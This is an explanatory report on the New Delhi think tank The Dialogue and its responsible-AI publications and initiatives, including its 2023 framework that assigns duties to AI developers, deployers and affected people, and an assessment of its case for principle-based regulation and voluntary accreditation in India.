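# The Dialogue's work on responsible AI in India

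## What is The Dialogue, and what has it published on responsible AI?

The Dialogue is a think tank in New Delhi that studies how India should govern digital technology. Since 2022 it has worked on responsible AI, meaning AI that is designed, built and used to be safe, fair and accountable to those it affects. Its two main publications on the subject are a 2023 paper that divides duties among the developers of an AI system, the organisations that deploy it and the people affected by its results, and a 2024 report that applies nine principles to finance and healthcare. The Dialogue has also run a coalition of companies and universities, helped Meta test a guide for Indian firms, and developed a scoring tool with an AI body set up by the state of Telangana.

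### The organisation

Kazim Rizvi, a lawyer, founded The Dialogue and still directs it. Its founding year is unconfirmed, but it was operating by December 2018. That month, *In conversation with Kazim Rizvi on AI, privacy and cross-border data flows* (2018), an interview on the blog of the data company Crayon Data, described it as an emerging think tank. Before founding it, Rizvi worked in the office of the politician Jay Panda and then led energy policy communications at the British High Commission in New Delhi.

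The Dialogue added AI to its subjects fairly late. Its staff write a column for the legal news site SCC Online, and the column's introduction, titled *The Dialogue*, lists topics ranging from privacy, encryption and the liability of online platforms to gaming and the future of work. The list doesn't include AI as a separate topic, though it is open-ended. The same introduction cites a 2021 University of Pennsylvania ranking that placed The Dialogue among ten think tanks to watch. That ranking drew on nominations from peers, so it measures reputation more than research quality.

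The Dialogue uses the usual methods of a policy institute. Inc42's *Kazim Rizvi* lists policy research, public discourse and capacity building. Its work on AI has included staff papers, articles, panel appearances and many meetings of companies, academics and officials, for which The Dialogue sets the agenda.

Staff job titles suggest that The Dialogue formed a separate AI team between 2023 and March 2024. In 2023 Kamesh Shekar managed the privacy and data governance programme, and Jameela Sahiba managed the one on emerging technologies. By March 2024 Sahiba was senior programme manager for a separate AI "vertical", the organisation's word for a subject team. An undated conference profile, 4YFN's *Speaker Bio*, lists Shekar as leading both the privacy and AI verticals. Both of them helped write the 2023 paper and the 2024 report. The team's current size is unconfirmed.

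### Who makes AI policy in India

The Dialogue addresses its work to a government in which no single body is responsible for AI policy. NITI Aayog, the central government's policy think tank, acted first, although it only advises and cannot regulate. According to SPRF's *Navigating India's AI Governance Framework* (2025), the finance minister told it in the 2018–19 budget speech to establish a national AI programme, and it responded by drafting the National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence. It published its Responsible AI papers in 2021 and 2022.

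The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) has since taken over the lead, and it issued the India AI Governance Guidelines in November 2025. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate (2026), a research group, judges that the guidelines supersede NITI Aayog's earlier policy work, although the government has never formally said so. The committee that drafted them was told to draw on existing laws, developments abroad and public feedback. According to PIB, the government's press office, the guidelines have four parts: seven guiding principles, a discussion of issues with recommendations, an action plan, and practical guidance for industry and regulators.

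Sector regulators hold the binding powers in their own fields, and they sometimes act before the ministry does. A committee of the Reserve Bank of India, which supervises banks, published seven principles for AI in finance on 13 August 2025. According to the legal directory Chambers and Partners, MeitY's guidelines then adapted those principles for every sector. The government was not planning a general AI law at that point, but *From Guidelines to Law* (Pattanaik, 2026) reports that it now thinks India may need one.

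A think tank with views on AI can take them to several government bodies. The Dialogue has dealt with MeitY, the central government's IT ministry, and with at least one state government.

### From Open Loop to the 2023 paper

The Dialogue's earliest confirmed AI project is a joint one with Meta through Open Loop, an international programme for "policy prototyping", in which companies try out a draft rule or guide and report how it works before it is finalised. *Open Loop*, a page by CeRAI, the responsible AI centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, describes the programme as "initiated and supported by Meta", with contributions from a consortium of regulators, businesses, academics and civil society groups.

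The Indian edition began with a roundtable in New Delhi on 11 October 2022. Open Loop lists Rizvi, Shekar and their colleague Shruti Shreya alongside members of Meta's India policy team, and the guests came from civil society, universities, industry and UNESCO. From January to August 2023, Meta, The Dialogue and ArtEZ University of the Arts, a Dutch institution, worked with 12 Indian companies that use AI. According to Open Loop's *Responsible AI Principles through Stakeholder Engagement*, the companies tested a prototype framework for involving stakeholders at each stage of an AI system's life and gave feedback on it. The organisers also used desk research, interviews, surveys and workshops. A test with 12 companies can show whether a guide is usable, but not whether it protects the people on whom the companies use AI. The programme's stated goal was narrower, to inform how companies put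 human-centred AI into practice.

Shekar and Sahiba wrote the first of the two main texts, *Principles for Enabling Responsible AI Innovations in India*, with two research associates, Bhavya Birla and Garima Saxena. The paper cites web pages consulted in June and August 2023, so they were writing it while Open Loop was still running and finished no earlier than mid-August. It proposes a governance structure for AI in India that places duties on deployers and affected people as well as developers, and that supports home-grown innovation. It opens with a survey of rules in India, the European Union, the United States and Brazil, along with the OECD's principles, and closes with a chapter on what government should do.

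The public text is a conference version on the website of GigaNet, an academic network for research on internet governance. Its pages are marked "For internal consumption | Not for Circulation". Rizvi spoke at GigaNet's 2023 symposium in Kyoto, which is probably where The Dialogue presented the paper. No final edition has surfaced, so it is unknown whether the paper changed substantively after the conference, and the draft's exact wording may not be the organisation's settled position.

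That caution applies to the definition of responsible AI. The paper sets out to define it but instead defines "reliability", as a by-product of a model being "trustworthy, safe, fair etc." The main objective of reliability, according to the paper, is to put human agency and well-being first while reducing risks for everyone involved. The definition is circular, because the paper also says that achieving reliable AI requires a trustworthy approach. This has little effect on the framework, which relies on the specific duties assigned later. The Dialogue uses "responsible", "reliable" and "trustworthy" almost interchangeably, and two of the three words appear in the title of the 2024 report.

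### The 2024 report

That report is "Towards Trustworthy AI: Sectoral Guidelines for Responsible Adoption", by Rama Veda Shree, Sahiba, Bhoomika Agarwal and Shekar. Sahiba (2024) described it in *Navigating the AI Horizon*, published in the online magazine Tech Policy Press on 8 March 2024. The report draws nine principles from existing AI regulation and suggests technical and organisational tools for applying each in finance and healthcare. It covers those sectors because financial transactions are sensitive and AI-supported decisions can be critical to patient care. The guidance is for developers, deployers and end-users, much the same groups as in the 2023 paper.

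The report looks like a continuation of the earlier project. It ends with three conditions for making the principles work, which are also the three headings of the 2023 paper's closing chapter: coordination among domestic regulators, international cooperation, and partnership between the public and private sectors. But the emphasis shifted from who answers for harm, where Shekar and colleagues had started, to trust, which Sahiba presents as the condition for society to take up AI at all. She cites a poll by the public relations firm Edelman in which trust in AI companies fell from 61% in 2019 to 53%. A bank or hospital deciding whether to buy an AI system would find Sahiba's report more useful than the 2023 paper.

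### CoRE-AI and the RAISE Index

The Coalition for Responsible Evolution of AI (CoRE-AI) launched in July 2024 with The Dialogue as its base and secretariat. BOOM's *India's CoRE-AI Coalition Unites Tech Giants And Academics To Promote Responsible AI* reported over 30 participants, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business AWS, the Indian IT company Infosys, Ashoka University, the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore, and start-ups such as CoRover.ai and Beatoven.ai. By the end of September, the coalition had more than 35 participants.

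CoRE-AI is a forum where members share knowledge about governance and skills. According to BOOM, it also aims to make sure that officials hear what industry, academia and start-ups think about AI regulation. Its executive committee includes Suparna Singh, who heads the company Frammer AI, and Sangeeta Gupta of NASSCOM, the trade association of India's technology industry. Business Today (2024) reported that, at the launch, Singh called for incentives for AI innovation and Gupta for conditions that help firms adopt AI. S. Krishnan, the most senior civil servant at MeitY, sent a video message of support. This shows that the coalition has the ministry's attention, but not that it has changed the ministry's views.

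The coalition's membership is narrower than "multi-stakeholder" might suggest. SAS (2024), the American data analytics company, announced on 30 September 2024 that it was joining, and listed the members as start-ups, think tanks, research organisations, universities and industry players. The list has no separate category for patients' groups, borrowers' groups or unions. Some of the think tanks may speak for them, but the coalition has no obvious place for affected people, even though The Dialogue's own framework treats them as one of the three parties to any AI system.

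The RAISE Index is the most recent product. The name stands for Responsible AI Standard and Ethics, and the index scores how far an AI system meets responsible AI principles, both in development and in use. Its first edition came out in January 2026 at the World Economic Forum in Davos, together with the launch of Aikam, an autonomous AI body within the government of Telangana. Analytics India Magazine's *Telangana Launches Aikam, Global AI Innovation Entity, at Davos* covered both without mentioning The Dialogue. The evidence for its part comes from a panel at the AI summit in India on 20 February 2026. In the transcript in Digital Watch's *Building the Next Wave of AI* (2026), the opening speaker, evidently Aikam's chief executive Phani Nagarjuna, says that Aikam and The Dialogue had developed the index over a year and a half of working together. Rizvi said much the same in closing. (The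 transcript spells Aikam as "ICOM".)

According to the opening speaker, the index combines requirements from the EU's AI Act, the risk management framework of the US standards agency NIST, and guidance from Singapore and the United Kingdom, so a company selling in several markets needs one assessment instead of four. It also adjusts to how mature the company is. The speaker described it as a first edition that would change through pilots and consultation. Its makers call it the first tool of its kind in India. Nobody on the panel offered results from companies that had used it.

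### Consultations and commentary

Less is confirmed about The Dialogue's consultation responses. No submission by it is confirmed in the public feedback that MeitY's committee had to consider before finishing the 2025 guidelines, though a think tank with this portfolio would be a natural contributor. Its confirmed commentary from 2025 and 2026 consists of public appearances. *Kazim Rizvi*, a speaker page from the Washington technology policy institute ITIF, links Rizvi to a discussion on 16 September 2025 about bringing developing countries into an American-led AI alliance. The other appearance is the February 2026 summit panel, which Shekar chaired with three guests: Arundhati Bhattacharya of the software company Salesforce and two heads of Indian AI firms, Karna Chokshi and Ankush Sabharwal. Rizvi told the audience that The Dialogue had hosted several events that week.

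### Funding and independence

The Dialogue's funders are unconfirmed, but this is not evidence that it keeps its donors secret or that they shape its conclusions. It is known to have working relationships with companies that have a stake in AI rules.

Shekar and colleagues thank four expert reviewers. The first is Reggie Townsend, a SAS vice president who runs the company's data ethics practice and at the time also sat on a committee advising the US president on AI. The others were a former AI researcher at Italy's data protection authority, a retired Indian civil servant who had worked on telecoms and competition, and a lawyer at the firm Mattos Filho. Having one reviewer in four from a vendor is unremarkable, and Shekar and colleagues take responsibility for any remaining errors. SAS joined CoRE-AI about a year later, but only the order of events links the review to the membership.

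Meta's case matters more when weighing The Dialogue's evidence. Meta started and supported Open Loop, and The Dialogue helped to run the Indian programme. Shekar, the corresponding author of the 2023 paper, was part of the team. Whether Meta paid The Dialogue for this is unconfirmed. Even if it didn't, Open Loop's Indian findings can't count as independent support for The Dialogue's publications, because they come from a project The Dialogue helped to run with a large AI developer.

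Close contact with technology companies is also normal in Indian AI policy. In its August 2021 paper on responsible AI, NITI Aayog thanks Google India and a Microsoft executive for their contributions, along with several professors and the World Economic Forum, its "knowledge partner" for the project.

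## How does its framework divide responsibility for harm from AI?

The 2023 paper divides responsibility by stage. Developers are responsible for a system's faults while they design, train and test it, deployers are responsible for how they use its results, and the people affected must use AI with care. These duties concern conduct and don't settle legal liability. The paper recommends that regulators accept that liabilities vary with the harm each party could cause, but it gives no formula for splitting a claim for damages between, say, a bank and its software supplier.

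### The complaint about developers

Shekar and colleagues object that most writing on AI risk deals only with developers. After surveying regulation in India and abroad, they conclude that governments also place the burden mainly on developers, but this is overstated. They acknowledge in a footnote that the EU's AI Act and NIST's risk framework give roles to other parties. The Brazilian bill in their survey would also cover organisations that deploy and use AI, with civil liability for operators as well as providers. Their framework is more distinctive in treating ordinary people as a group with duties of their own.

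The paper uses a cylinder of cooking gas to illustrate the need for a wider view. Even if the manufacturer takes almost every precaution, the cylinder can cause an accident if a household handles it badly. Similarly, a carefully built AI system can do damage if a deployer misuses it or the people it affects don't understand it. The analogy shows that safe design isn't enough, but it fits less well when it comes to who gets hurt. A household that mishandles a cylinder mainly endangers itself, while a bank that misuses a credit model harms its applicants, who didn't choose the model and can't inspect it.

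### Three groups and seven stages

Deployers include banks, hospitals, schools and police forces. The paper calls the third group the "impact population", which covers everyone who uses a system or is affected by its results. A company that builds a system for its own use has the duties of both a developer and a deployer. The paper also mentions "AI users", the deployer's employees who operate the system, but doesn't list separate duties for them. That is a gap, because the framework depends heavily on people like the loan officer who must decide whether to overrule a model.

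The seven lifecycle stages are an adaptation of OECD and NIST models. Five of them belong to the developer:

- planning and design
- collecting and processing data
- building the model
- verification and validation, when the developer tests the model on measures such as accuracy
- deployment and operationalisation, when the developer pilots the system, checks that it complies with regulations and puts it into production

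In the sixth stage, confusingly named "actual operationalisation", the deployer starts to use the system for its own decisions and services. The seventh, "direct usage", covers members of the public who use the system themselves, and it doesn't arise for every system. For example, a loan applicant may never use the bank's credit model, so she belongs to the impact population but the seventh stage doesn't apply to her.

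### Impact and harm

The paper separates impact from harm to match each with the party who can prevent it. Impact is a measurable feature of a system's results, such as the share of wrong predictions or a difference in error rates between groups. Harm is the injury that follows when someone acts on those results. A developer can reduce the errors, but the deployer decides whether somebody loses a job or a loan because of one.

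The paper illustrates both impact and harm with a model for predicting which pupils would drop out of school. Its developers had used race directly as a predictor, and the impact was that its results differed widely by race. Schools then used the model to decide which pupils should study maths and science, and black students in the United States bore most of the harm.

Shekar and colleagues want developers to keep measured impact as close as possible to actual harm. At the planning stage, developers should ask experts and community representatives what injuries a system could cause, and set their error limits accordingly. This is sensible because a system can pass its tests and still do harm. The paper mentions tools built to predict whether an offender will commit another crime, which others then used to decide the length of sentences. A judge can't work out what sentence someone deserves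 from a prediction of reoffending, even an accurate one.

The distinction works best for predictions and decisions. If a developer's training data leak, the people in those data suffer before any deployer has acted. Much the same is true of an author whose book a developer copies without permission. The paper includes weak data security and unlicensed copying among its causes, but its definition of harm begins with a deployer or a user, so it doesn't cover these cases well.

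### How exclusion builds up

The paper traces five problems through the lifecycle: exclusion, false predictions, copyright infringement, privacy infringement and "information disorder", its term for the spread of false or misleading content. Shekar and colleagues chose these because they had somewhat more reported cases. They attribute some causes of the last three to the impact population, whose members may reuse generated text without attribution, type confidential information into a chatbot, or pass on false claims. They attribute every cause of exclusion and false predictions to developers or deployers.

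Exclusion can begin before a developer collects any data. The paper gives the hypothetical example of designers who grew up with patriarchal norms and might not notice that their idea leaves women out. The data can then add two kinds of bias. Historical bias is past discrimination reflected accurately in the data, so collecting more of the same data makes it worse. Representation bias comes from missing or one-sided data, such as a set of images in which every Indian woman wears traditional dress.

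Other causes of harm arise while the developer builds the model. The developer may choose a poor stand-in for what it wants to measure, or pursue one aim in a way that undermines another. The paper's example of the latter is differential privacy, which protects individuals by adding statistical noise but can also reduce the influence of small groups on the results. The developer may also fail to provide "human navigators", people who guide others through a system in a field such as healthcare. These faults can go unnoticed if nobody reviews the model's output during validation. The final pilot may also fail to reveal them if its benchmark has the same gaps as the training data.

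A deployer can cause exclusion even when the developer has taken every precaution. The deployer may use the system for a purpose the developer never intended, as in the sentencing case. Its staff may accept results that confirm what they already believe, or rely on the system as their only source of truth. People the system wrongly excludes may have no human to complain to, so the developer never hears about the fault.

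Staff may also lack the authority to overrule the system. The paper cites a patient who couldn't get pain medication because hospital software had confused her medical history with her dog's. She tried to correct the mistake, but the doctors were afraid to override the software. Shekar and colleagues conclude that staff won't make hard decisions without protection and incentives. This is one of the paper's most useful observations, since a deployer could easily allow staff to override the system and then punish them for doing so.

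### From principles to duties

Agreement on principles has produced little action. The paper cites a survey IBM published in April 2022, in which about 80% of chief executives were willing to build AI ethics into their business practices. Fewer than a quarter of their organisations had put their principles into operation, and fewer than 20% of respondents said their company's actions consistently matched them. Companies were describing themselves, so actual practice may have been worse. The problem remained in 2025, when RAi UK's *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, a British white paper, still aimed to get the lessons of earlier research programmes into industry practice.

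Shekar and colleagues respond by attaching principles to each stage and suggesting ways to carry them out. Their text allocates the principles as follows:

| Stage | Who acts | Principles |
|---|---|---|
| Plan and design | Developer | Human-in-the-loop; fairness; accuracy; transparency and explainability; governance; awareness of the law; awareness of side effects |
| Collect and process data | Developer | Data quality and diversity; fairness; data provenance; transparency and explainability; governance; data veracity; data security; data protection; intellectual property |
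| Build and use model | Developer | Future-proofing; alignment with human values; fairness; explainability; governance; privacy by design; human-AI interaction; safety; intellectual property |
| Verification and validation | Developer | Human-in-the-loop; impact assessment; reliability and safety; transparency and explainability; governance; accuracy; awareness |
| Deployment and operationalisation | Developer | Human-in-the-loop; impact assessment; reliability and safety; transparency and explainability; governance; accuracy; awareness |
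| Actual operationalisation | Deployer | Human-in-the-loop; impact assessment; accessibility; transparency and explainability; governance; fairness; human autonomy; data security; data protection; capacity |
| Direct usage | Impact population | Awareness; upskilling; responsibility |

Developers have 39 of these 52 entries, deployers have ten and the impact population has three. The paper objects to the focus on developers but still gives them three-quarters of the list. That is defensible, because they control most of the stages and can fix many faults before anyone buys the system. The count is a poor guide to the weight of each duty, though, and the paper doesn't specify which duties a small firm should meet first.

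The paper recommends that developers consult the communities a system will affect while the system is still an idea, and check whether AI would help with the problems those communities have. It suggests scoring the idea on a "fairness index" with four parts: whether the system is relevant to the people concerned, whether it serves different groups among them, whether it can work where power is unequal, and what discrimination it might cause. Developers should then document where their data came from and how they processed it. Before release, they should test the system, including by "red teaming", or deliberately attacking it to find its weaknesses. They should also write a guide for deployers describing the problems the tests revealed.

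Deployers should review results before acting on them and allow staff to change or reject them. They should compare outcomes across demographic groups, audit the system periodically, and keep a register of its data flows and risks for the auditors. If the system causes harm, they should correct it and offer redress, which may include compensation. The same principle can therefore require different things of different parties. For a developer, accountability may mean better internal processes and board supervision, while a deployer has to answer to the people its decisions affect.

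The advice on government systems is more demanding. Where a system affects people's life or liberty, for instance by predicting reoffending or tax fraud, Shekar and colleagues recommend a model that is explainable by design. They advise against building an opaque model and explaining its results afterwards, although they accept this approach elsewhere. They base this advice on the legal doctrine of natural justice, which requires the state to give reasons to people subject to its decisions. The argument is good because an explanation that only approximates how a model works may not give the real reason for a decision. The paper addresses the advice to developers, but a government buyer would probably have to write it into the contract.

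The framework gives the impact population three duties, all about its own conduct. People should learn how AI systems use their data and remember that the results can be wrong or biased. They should keep their skills up to date, avoid sharing sensitive information indiscriminately, and check claims against several credible sources before passing them on, especially claims that fit their beliefs.

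### A lending example

In a hypothetical case, a bank uses a model to screen loan applications, and 1,000 creditworthy people apply from each of two groups, A and B. The model wrongly rejects 50 people in group A and 150 in group B. The impact is these error rates of 5% and 15%, which the developer could have measured before selling the model. If the bank automatically refuses everyone the model rejects, all 200 people suffer harm, because each loses a loan they would have repaid.

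Now suppose that loan officers review the rejections and approve half of the creditworthy applicants the model rejected in each group. That leaves 25 people in group A and 75 in group B, so the number harmed falls from 200 to 100. But creditworthy people in group B are still three times as likely to be wrongly denied a loan. To close the gap through review alone, the officers would have to approve 125 of the 150 people in group B while still approving only 25 of the 50 in group A. It would be better for the developer to find out why the model makes more mistakes about group B and fix the cause.

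The example assumes the bank knows who is creditworthy, but a real lender rarely learns whether someone it refused would have repaid. It can compare refusal rates between groups, but a difference in those rates doesn't prove that it wrongly refuses one group more often. The deployer's duty to monitor for discrimination is therefore harder to fulfil in lending than the paper suggests, and the bank would need good test results from the developer as well as its own records.

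### What the 2024 report adds

The 2024 report has a shorter list of principles, which apply across the whole lifecycle. Sahiba gives nine:

- fairness, including freedom from discrimination
- safe and reliable operation
- accountability
- transparency, including results that people can have explained to them
- privacy and the protection of personal data
- people's freedom to decide for themselves
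- governance, including oversight of the system
- sustainability, both social and environmental
- contestability

Contestability, the ability to challenge a decision, is the most valuable addition for affected people. In the 2023 paper, redress was part of the deployer's duty of transparency, and the impact population's list did not mention challenging decisions. An appeal is more useful to a rejected applicant in group B than general knowledge about AI. Sustainability is also new as a separate principle.

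Sahiba uses transparency to show how the measures differ by sector. In finance, the technical measures are documentation, audits and the choice of model, and the non-technical ones are regulatory compliance, ethical AI committees and education for end-users. In healthcare, the technical measures are interpretable systems, third-party audits and easy-to-use interfaces. Hospitals should also work with experts, obtain informed consent, and train health professionals and students. Some tools serve several principles. An audit, for example, could reveal unfair results as well as missing documentation.

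The healthcare measures suit the setting because a doctor has to understand a recommendation before explaining it to a patient. But Sahiba describes kinds of tools rather than standards, so a hospital would still have to decide what an auditor should test and how much a patient needs to know before consenting.

### Limits of the framework

Shekar and colleagues drew the causes in their 2023 paper from a literature review. They call the review "meta-analytic", but they don't combine statistical results or estimate how often each cause leads to harm. Their list of causes is a good checklist for an investigation, but a company can't use it to decide where to spend its money. For example, the paper doesn't show whether an Indian bank would prevent more exclusion by improving its data or by training its loan officers. The paper also stresses caste and patriarchy as Indian concerns, yet its main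 real-world cases of exclusion come from the United States.

The framework also gives little help when principles conflict. Shekar and colleagues acknowledge that differential privacy can clash with fair representation, and that a more diverse dataset may contain more copyrighted work. They advise confronting such trade-offs and developing criteria for choosing between outcomes, but they don't propose any criteria. They recommend that developers use differential privacy without causing underrepresentation, which leaves a developer who can't do both to decide without guidance.

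The duties of the impact population may be unfair. The paper suggests that people should keep up with AI through industry publications, research papers, conferences and webinars, which is unrealistic for most borrowers or patients. Even a well-informed applicant can't correct a bank's training data or make a loan officer reconsider. The duties make more sense for chatbot users, who can choose what to type in or share.

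Shekar and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They write that awareness and training can reach people only with help from developers, deployers and the public sector, and that awareness programmes must meet the needs of groups such as children, the elderly and disabled people. This makes the demands more reasonable, but the paper doesn't settle who would pay for the help or what should happen if none comes. Their answer also addresses a lack of knowledge more than a lack of power. If a bank wrongly refuses someone, the deployer's duties to allow human override and provide redress protect her more than any of the three duties assigned to her.

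## What kind of regulation does it want, and how strong is its case?

The Dialogue wants principle-based regulation, which sets the aims that developers and deployers must meet and leaves much of the method to them and to sector regulators. It also wants better coordination between regulators, independent audits and an accreditation scheme. Its case for flexible rules is good, but its case for relying on voluntary accreditation is much weaker. The 2023 paper also gives little guidance on which AI systems need the strictest treatment.

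Shekar and colleagues call a single, consistent AI regulation the ideal for India in the long term, and propose that existing regulators coordinate in the short term. They write that any draft law must be principle-based. They don't say when the short term should end.

Their argument has four main premises:

- AI changes faster than legislatures can write laws and update legal definitions.
- Principles stay useful for longer than detailed rules.
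- Countries already share many principles, so they have a basis for cooperation.
- A uniform rulebook might make companies comply, at a cost, without winning their cooperation.

### Why laws fall behind

The first premise is that the technology may have changed by the time a legislature agrees on a rule, which is known as the pacing problem. Definitions are especially likely to become outdated. The OECD's 2019 definition of AI covered systems that produce predictions, recommendations or decisions. It left out systems that generate content, which were booming when Shekar and colleagues wrote. The EU's AI Act added "content" to this list.

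The paper describes two ways to define AI. One compares machines with people, as the US Department of Defense did in 2018 when it referred to tasks that normally require human intelligence. This kind of definition adapts more easily to new technology. The other describes what the system technically does, which is more precise and makes it easier for countries to align their laws.

The OECD example shows that definitions go out of date, but also that legislators can update them. A framework of principles needs a definition too. Shekar and colleagues accept this in their closing chapter, where they make agreeing on what counts as AI the first step in coordinating India's laws.

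The Dialogue pairs the pacing problem with the Collingridge dilemma about when to regulate. A government can control a new technology fairly easily, but doesn't yet know what harm it will do. If the government waits to find out, the technology may be too widespread to control.

Suppose a state plans to use facial recognition to identify people collecting subsidised food. Before the launch, it could easily keep a clerk at each shop to check identity cards, but it doesn't know how often the system will fail. Three years later, it knows the failure rate, but by then it may have dismissed the clerks and signed a long contract.

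The dilemma is therefore as much a reason not to wait as a reason not to act too soon. A sensible response is to impose early requirements that are cheap and easy to revise, such as keeping the clerks. India's own plans show how waiting can drag on. On 8 October 2026 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month. By 6 December the paper was late, and MeitY was citing developments in advanced AI models as the reason, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). Models will keep developing, so the same reason could justify any further delay.

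### Do principles last longer?

The claim that principles outlast detailed rules is plausible. A requirement that staff be able to overrule a system makes sense for both an old credit model and a new AI agent, while a rule prescribing a particular statistical test may suit only the credit model. But Shekar and colleagues offer little evidence for the claim, and their supporting footnote cites a single news article.

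Principles last partly because they leave difficult details to be decided later, such as how much explanation a borrower should get or how large a difference in error rates is acceptable. A large bank can pay lawyers to work these out, but a small lender might prefer a checklist, even one that needs replacing every few years.

A binding law can also be flexible. In their survey of foreign rules, Shekar and colleagues praise the EU's AI Act because regulators can place new uses of AI in its existing risk categories. An Indian law could do something similar by fixing broad duties in the statute and letting regulators update the technical requirements. That AI changes quickly is a good reason to keep technical detail out of an act of parliament, but not a reason to leave companies free to ignore the principles.

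### Shared principles and different laws

Forty-two countries adopted the OECD's AI principles in 2019. Shekar and colleagues find the same ideas in the frameworks of the EU, Brazil, India and the United States, especially human-centred values, fairness, transparency and accountability. They want India to use this common ground to promote their framework abroad. They suggest doing this through forums such as UNESCO, the OECD Development Centre, the Quad (India, the United States, Japan and Australia) and the Global Partnership on AI, whose 2023 summit India chaired.

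Cooperation could spare exporters from conflicting requirements and let regulators learn from each other's mistakes. Under the proposal, each country would keep some discretion over how to apply the principles, but it should stay close to the framework's aims and follow fair procedures for granting exemptions.

The agreement may be shallower than it looks. Shekar and colleagues concede in a footnote that transparency or explainability may mean different things in Brazil and the United States. For example, two countries could both require a bank to be transparent, but one might mean that it must tell applicants it uses AI, and the other that it must give each rejected applicant the reasons.

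Their survey also shows that countries enforce similar principles in very different ways. The EU's proposal treated some uses of AI as an unacceptable risk. Brazil's bill would create a new regulator to enforce its rules. NIST's framework is a set of practices that organisations can choose to follow. International agreement on principles therefore doesn't settle how strictly India should enforce them.

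The paper's guidance for governments doesn't resolve this either. Under its "Trinity thumb rule", countries should pursue safety, cooperation and growth without sacrificing one for another. That works when the aims are compatible, but a regulator also needs to know what to do when a safety test would delay a profitable product.

### Coordinating India's regulators

The most practical part of the proposal concerns laws and regulators that India already has. Shekar and colleagues include data protection, consumer, competition and intellectual property law among the horizontal rules, which apply in every sector. Vertical rules apply in one sector, as the Reserve Bank of India's do in finance. The Reserve Bank licenses some financial technology firms directly and regulates others through the banks that use their products, so it can influence an AI developer through the bank that deploys its system,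 without a new law.

Once officials agree on a definition of AI, Shekar and colleagues want them to remove overlaps and conflicts between the laws that apply across sectors, and to extend the older ones to AI. For instance, data protection law may require a company to appoint a privacy officer, while other staff handle other AI risks, some of which also affect privacy. Coordinated rules would clarify who is responsible for what. Sector regulators would then adapt the principles to their own fields.

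This suits banking and insurance, which have established regulators. It is less helpful for an employer that uses AI to screen job applicants, because the employer may have no regulator comparable to the Reserve Bank.

Shekar and colleagues also recognise a serious risk that some regulators might ignore their framework and others might interpret it in different ways. Companies wouldn't know what to comply with, and some could arrange their business to come under the most lenient regulator. This problem is worse with principles than with detailed rules, because principles leave more to interpret, and letting each sector tailor them adds variation. The paper calls for "high-level coordination" to prevent this, but doesn't name a body with the power to settle disagreements.

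### Audits and accreditation

Shekar and colleagues base their argument for cooperation on the variety of organisations that build and use AI, from large technology companies to small firms and government agencies. They worry that a uniform approach would be costly and wouldn't build a good relationship between companies and the state. They give no figures, but the concern about cost is reasonable for small firms. An audit costing one million rupees would take 10% of the annual revenue of a firm that earns ten million, but only 0.01% for one that earns ten billion. This is a stronger argument for scaling the requirements to firm size or subsidising small firms than for making the requirements optional.

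The paper's alternative is to use market incentives. An independent agency would audit developers and deployers against the principles assigned to them, and the government or an authorised body would accredit those that do well, giving them a competitive edge. Accreditation would have a nominal cost and include safeguards for confidential information. It should be demanding enough to make companies improve how they protect the people their systems affect.

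The paper implies, but doesn't state, that accreditation would be voluntary, since it can give a company a competitive edge only if others lack it. The incentive could work when a hospital chooses between two suppliers. It is much weaker when the person at risk isn't the customer, as in bank lending. A police force has no competitors, and a fraudster who makes deepfakes won't apply for accreditation.

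Accreditation would still be useful if the government refused to buy high-risk systems without it. The paper would also need to specify who pays for the audits. A thorough audit could be expensive even if the accreditation fee is nominal, and an auditor that relies on income from the company it audits has a reason to be lenient.

### How far does it support risk-proportionate rules?

The Dialogue's 2023 paper leans towards risk-proportionate regulation, which sets stricter requirements as the likelihood and severity of harm grow, but it does not set out a scheme. Shekar and colleagues approve of the EU's risk categories, object to uniform rules, and give stricter advice for government systems that affect life or liberty. They also think liability should vary with potential harm.

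But their chapter on implementation has no risk tiers. It varies the rules by sector and by the party's role, which alone doesn't separate high-risk uses from low-risk ones. A hospital may use one AI system to schedule appointments and another to read cancer scans. The sector and the hospital's role as deployer are the same for both, but an error in the second could kill a patient. A health regulator could distinguish between them when it tailors the principles, but the paper has no criteria for doing so.

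The 2024 report for finance and healthcare takes the same general approach. Sahiba calls for domestic rules that fit with existing sectoral ones, and for public-private partnerships that use market mechanisms. The Dialogue seems sympathetic to risk-proportionate rules, but neither text lists high-risk uses or sets out duties for them.

### The case for binding rights

Indian digital rights groups want duties that people can enforce. In *Ensuring that AI technology genuinely benefits the users*, the Internet Freedom Foundation, a New Delhi group, summarises its objections to a NITI Aayog draft on enforcement, including that the private sector needs robust regulation and that certain uses of AI should be restricted based on their risk.

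In its response to MeitY's draft guidelines, the Internet Freedom Foundation (2025) argued that principles often remain aspirations without enforcement. It called for legislation requiring external audits and algorithmic impact assessments, which examine a system's likely effects on people. It also wanted AI rules to be based on the constitutional rights to equality, free expression, and life and personal liberty. A person treated unfairly by an AI system can demand a remedy if the treatment breaches their rights, but must rely on the deployer's willingness to correct it if it only departs from good practice.

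The foundation is most concerned about the state's use of AI. In *Green Light for AI, Orange for Rights*, a November 2025 article in The Wire, it objects that the final guidelines create no public register of algorithms used in welfare or policing and no explicit right to a human alternative for essential services. It adds that failed biometric matches can already exclude people from food rations. Pattanaik likewise argues for a risk-based AI law that holds the state to the same standard as businesses.

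These criticisms are aimed at government policy, but they also apply to The Dialogue's reliance on accreditation. The foundation says self-regulation often delays accountability in fast-moving, profitable industries, though its article doesn't describe a particular study. The IBM survey in The Dialogue's own 2023 paper provides some support, since it found a wide gap between what companies endorsed and what they did.

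There is no confirmed direct reply from The Dialogue, but Shekar and colleagues had already made some points that could serve as one. They want independent auditors, existing laws applied to AI, and eventually a single AI regulation. The two sides agree on more than their language suggests. The Internet Freedom Foundation wants high-risk systems, such as those in law enforcement, to face different rules from simple chatbots, and it too complains about fragmented policy. They mainly disagree over whether audits and redress should be compulsory.

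They also differ over existing law. Shekar and colleagues stress how many laws already apply to AI, while the foundation argues that these were written for human decisions and often miss problems such as automated profiling or biased algorithms in gig work. For example, an algorithm might use a person's address as a stand-in for caste without recording caste. The Dialogue proposes extending older laws, which could close some of these gaps if the amendments were specific enough.

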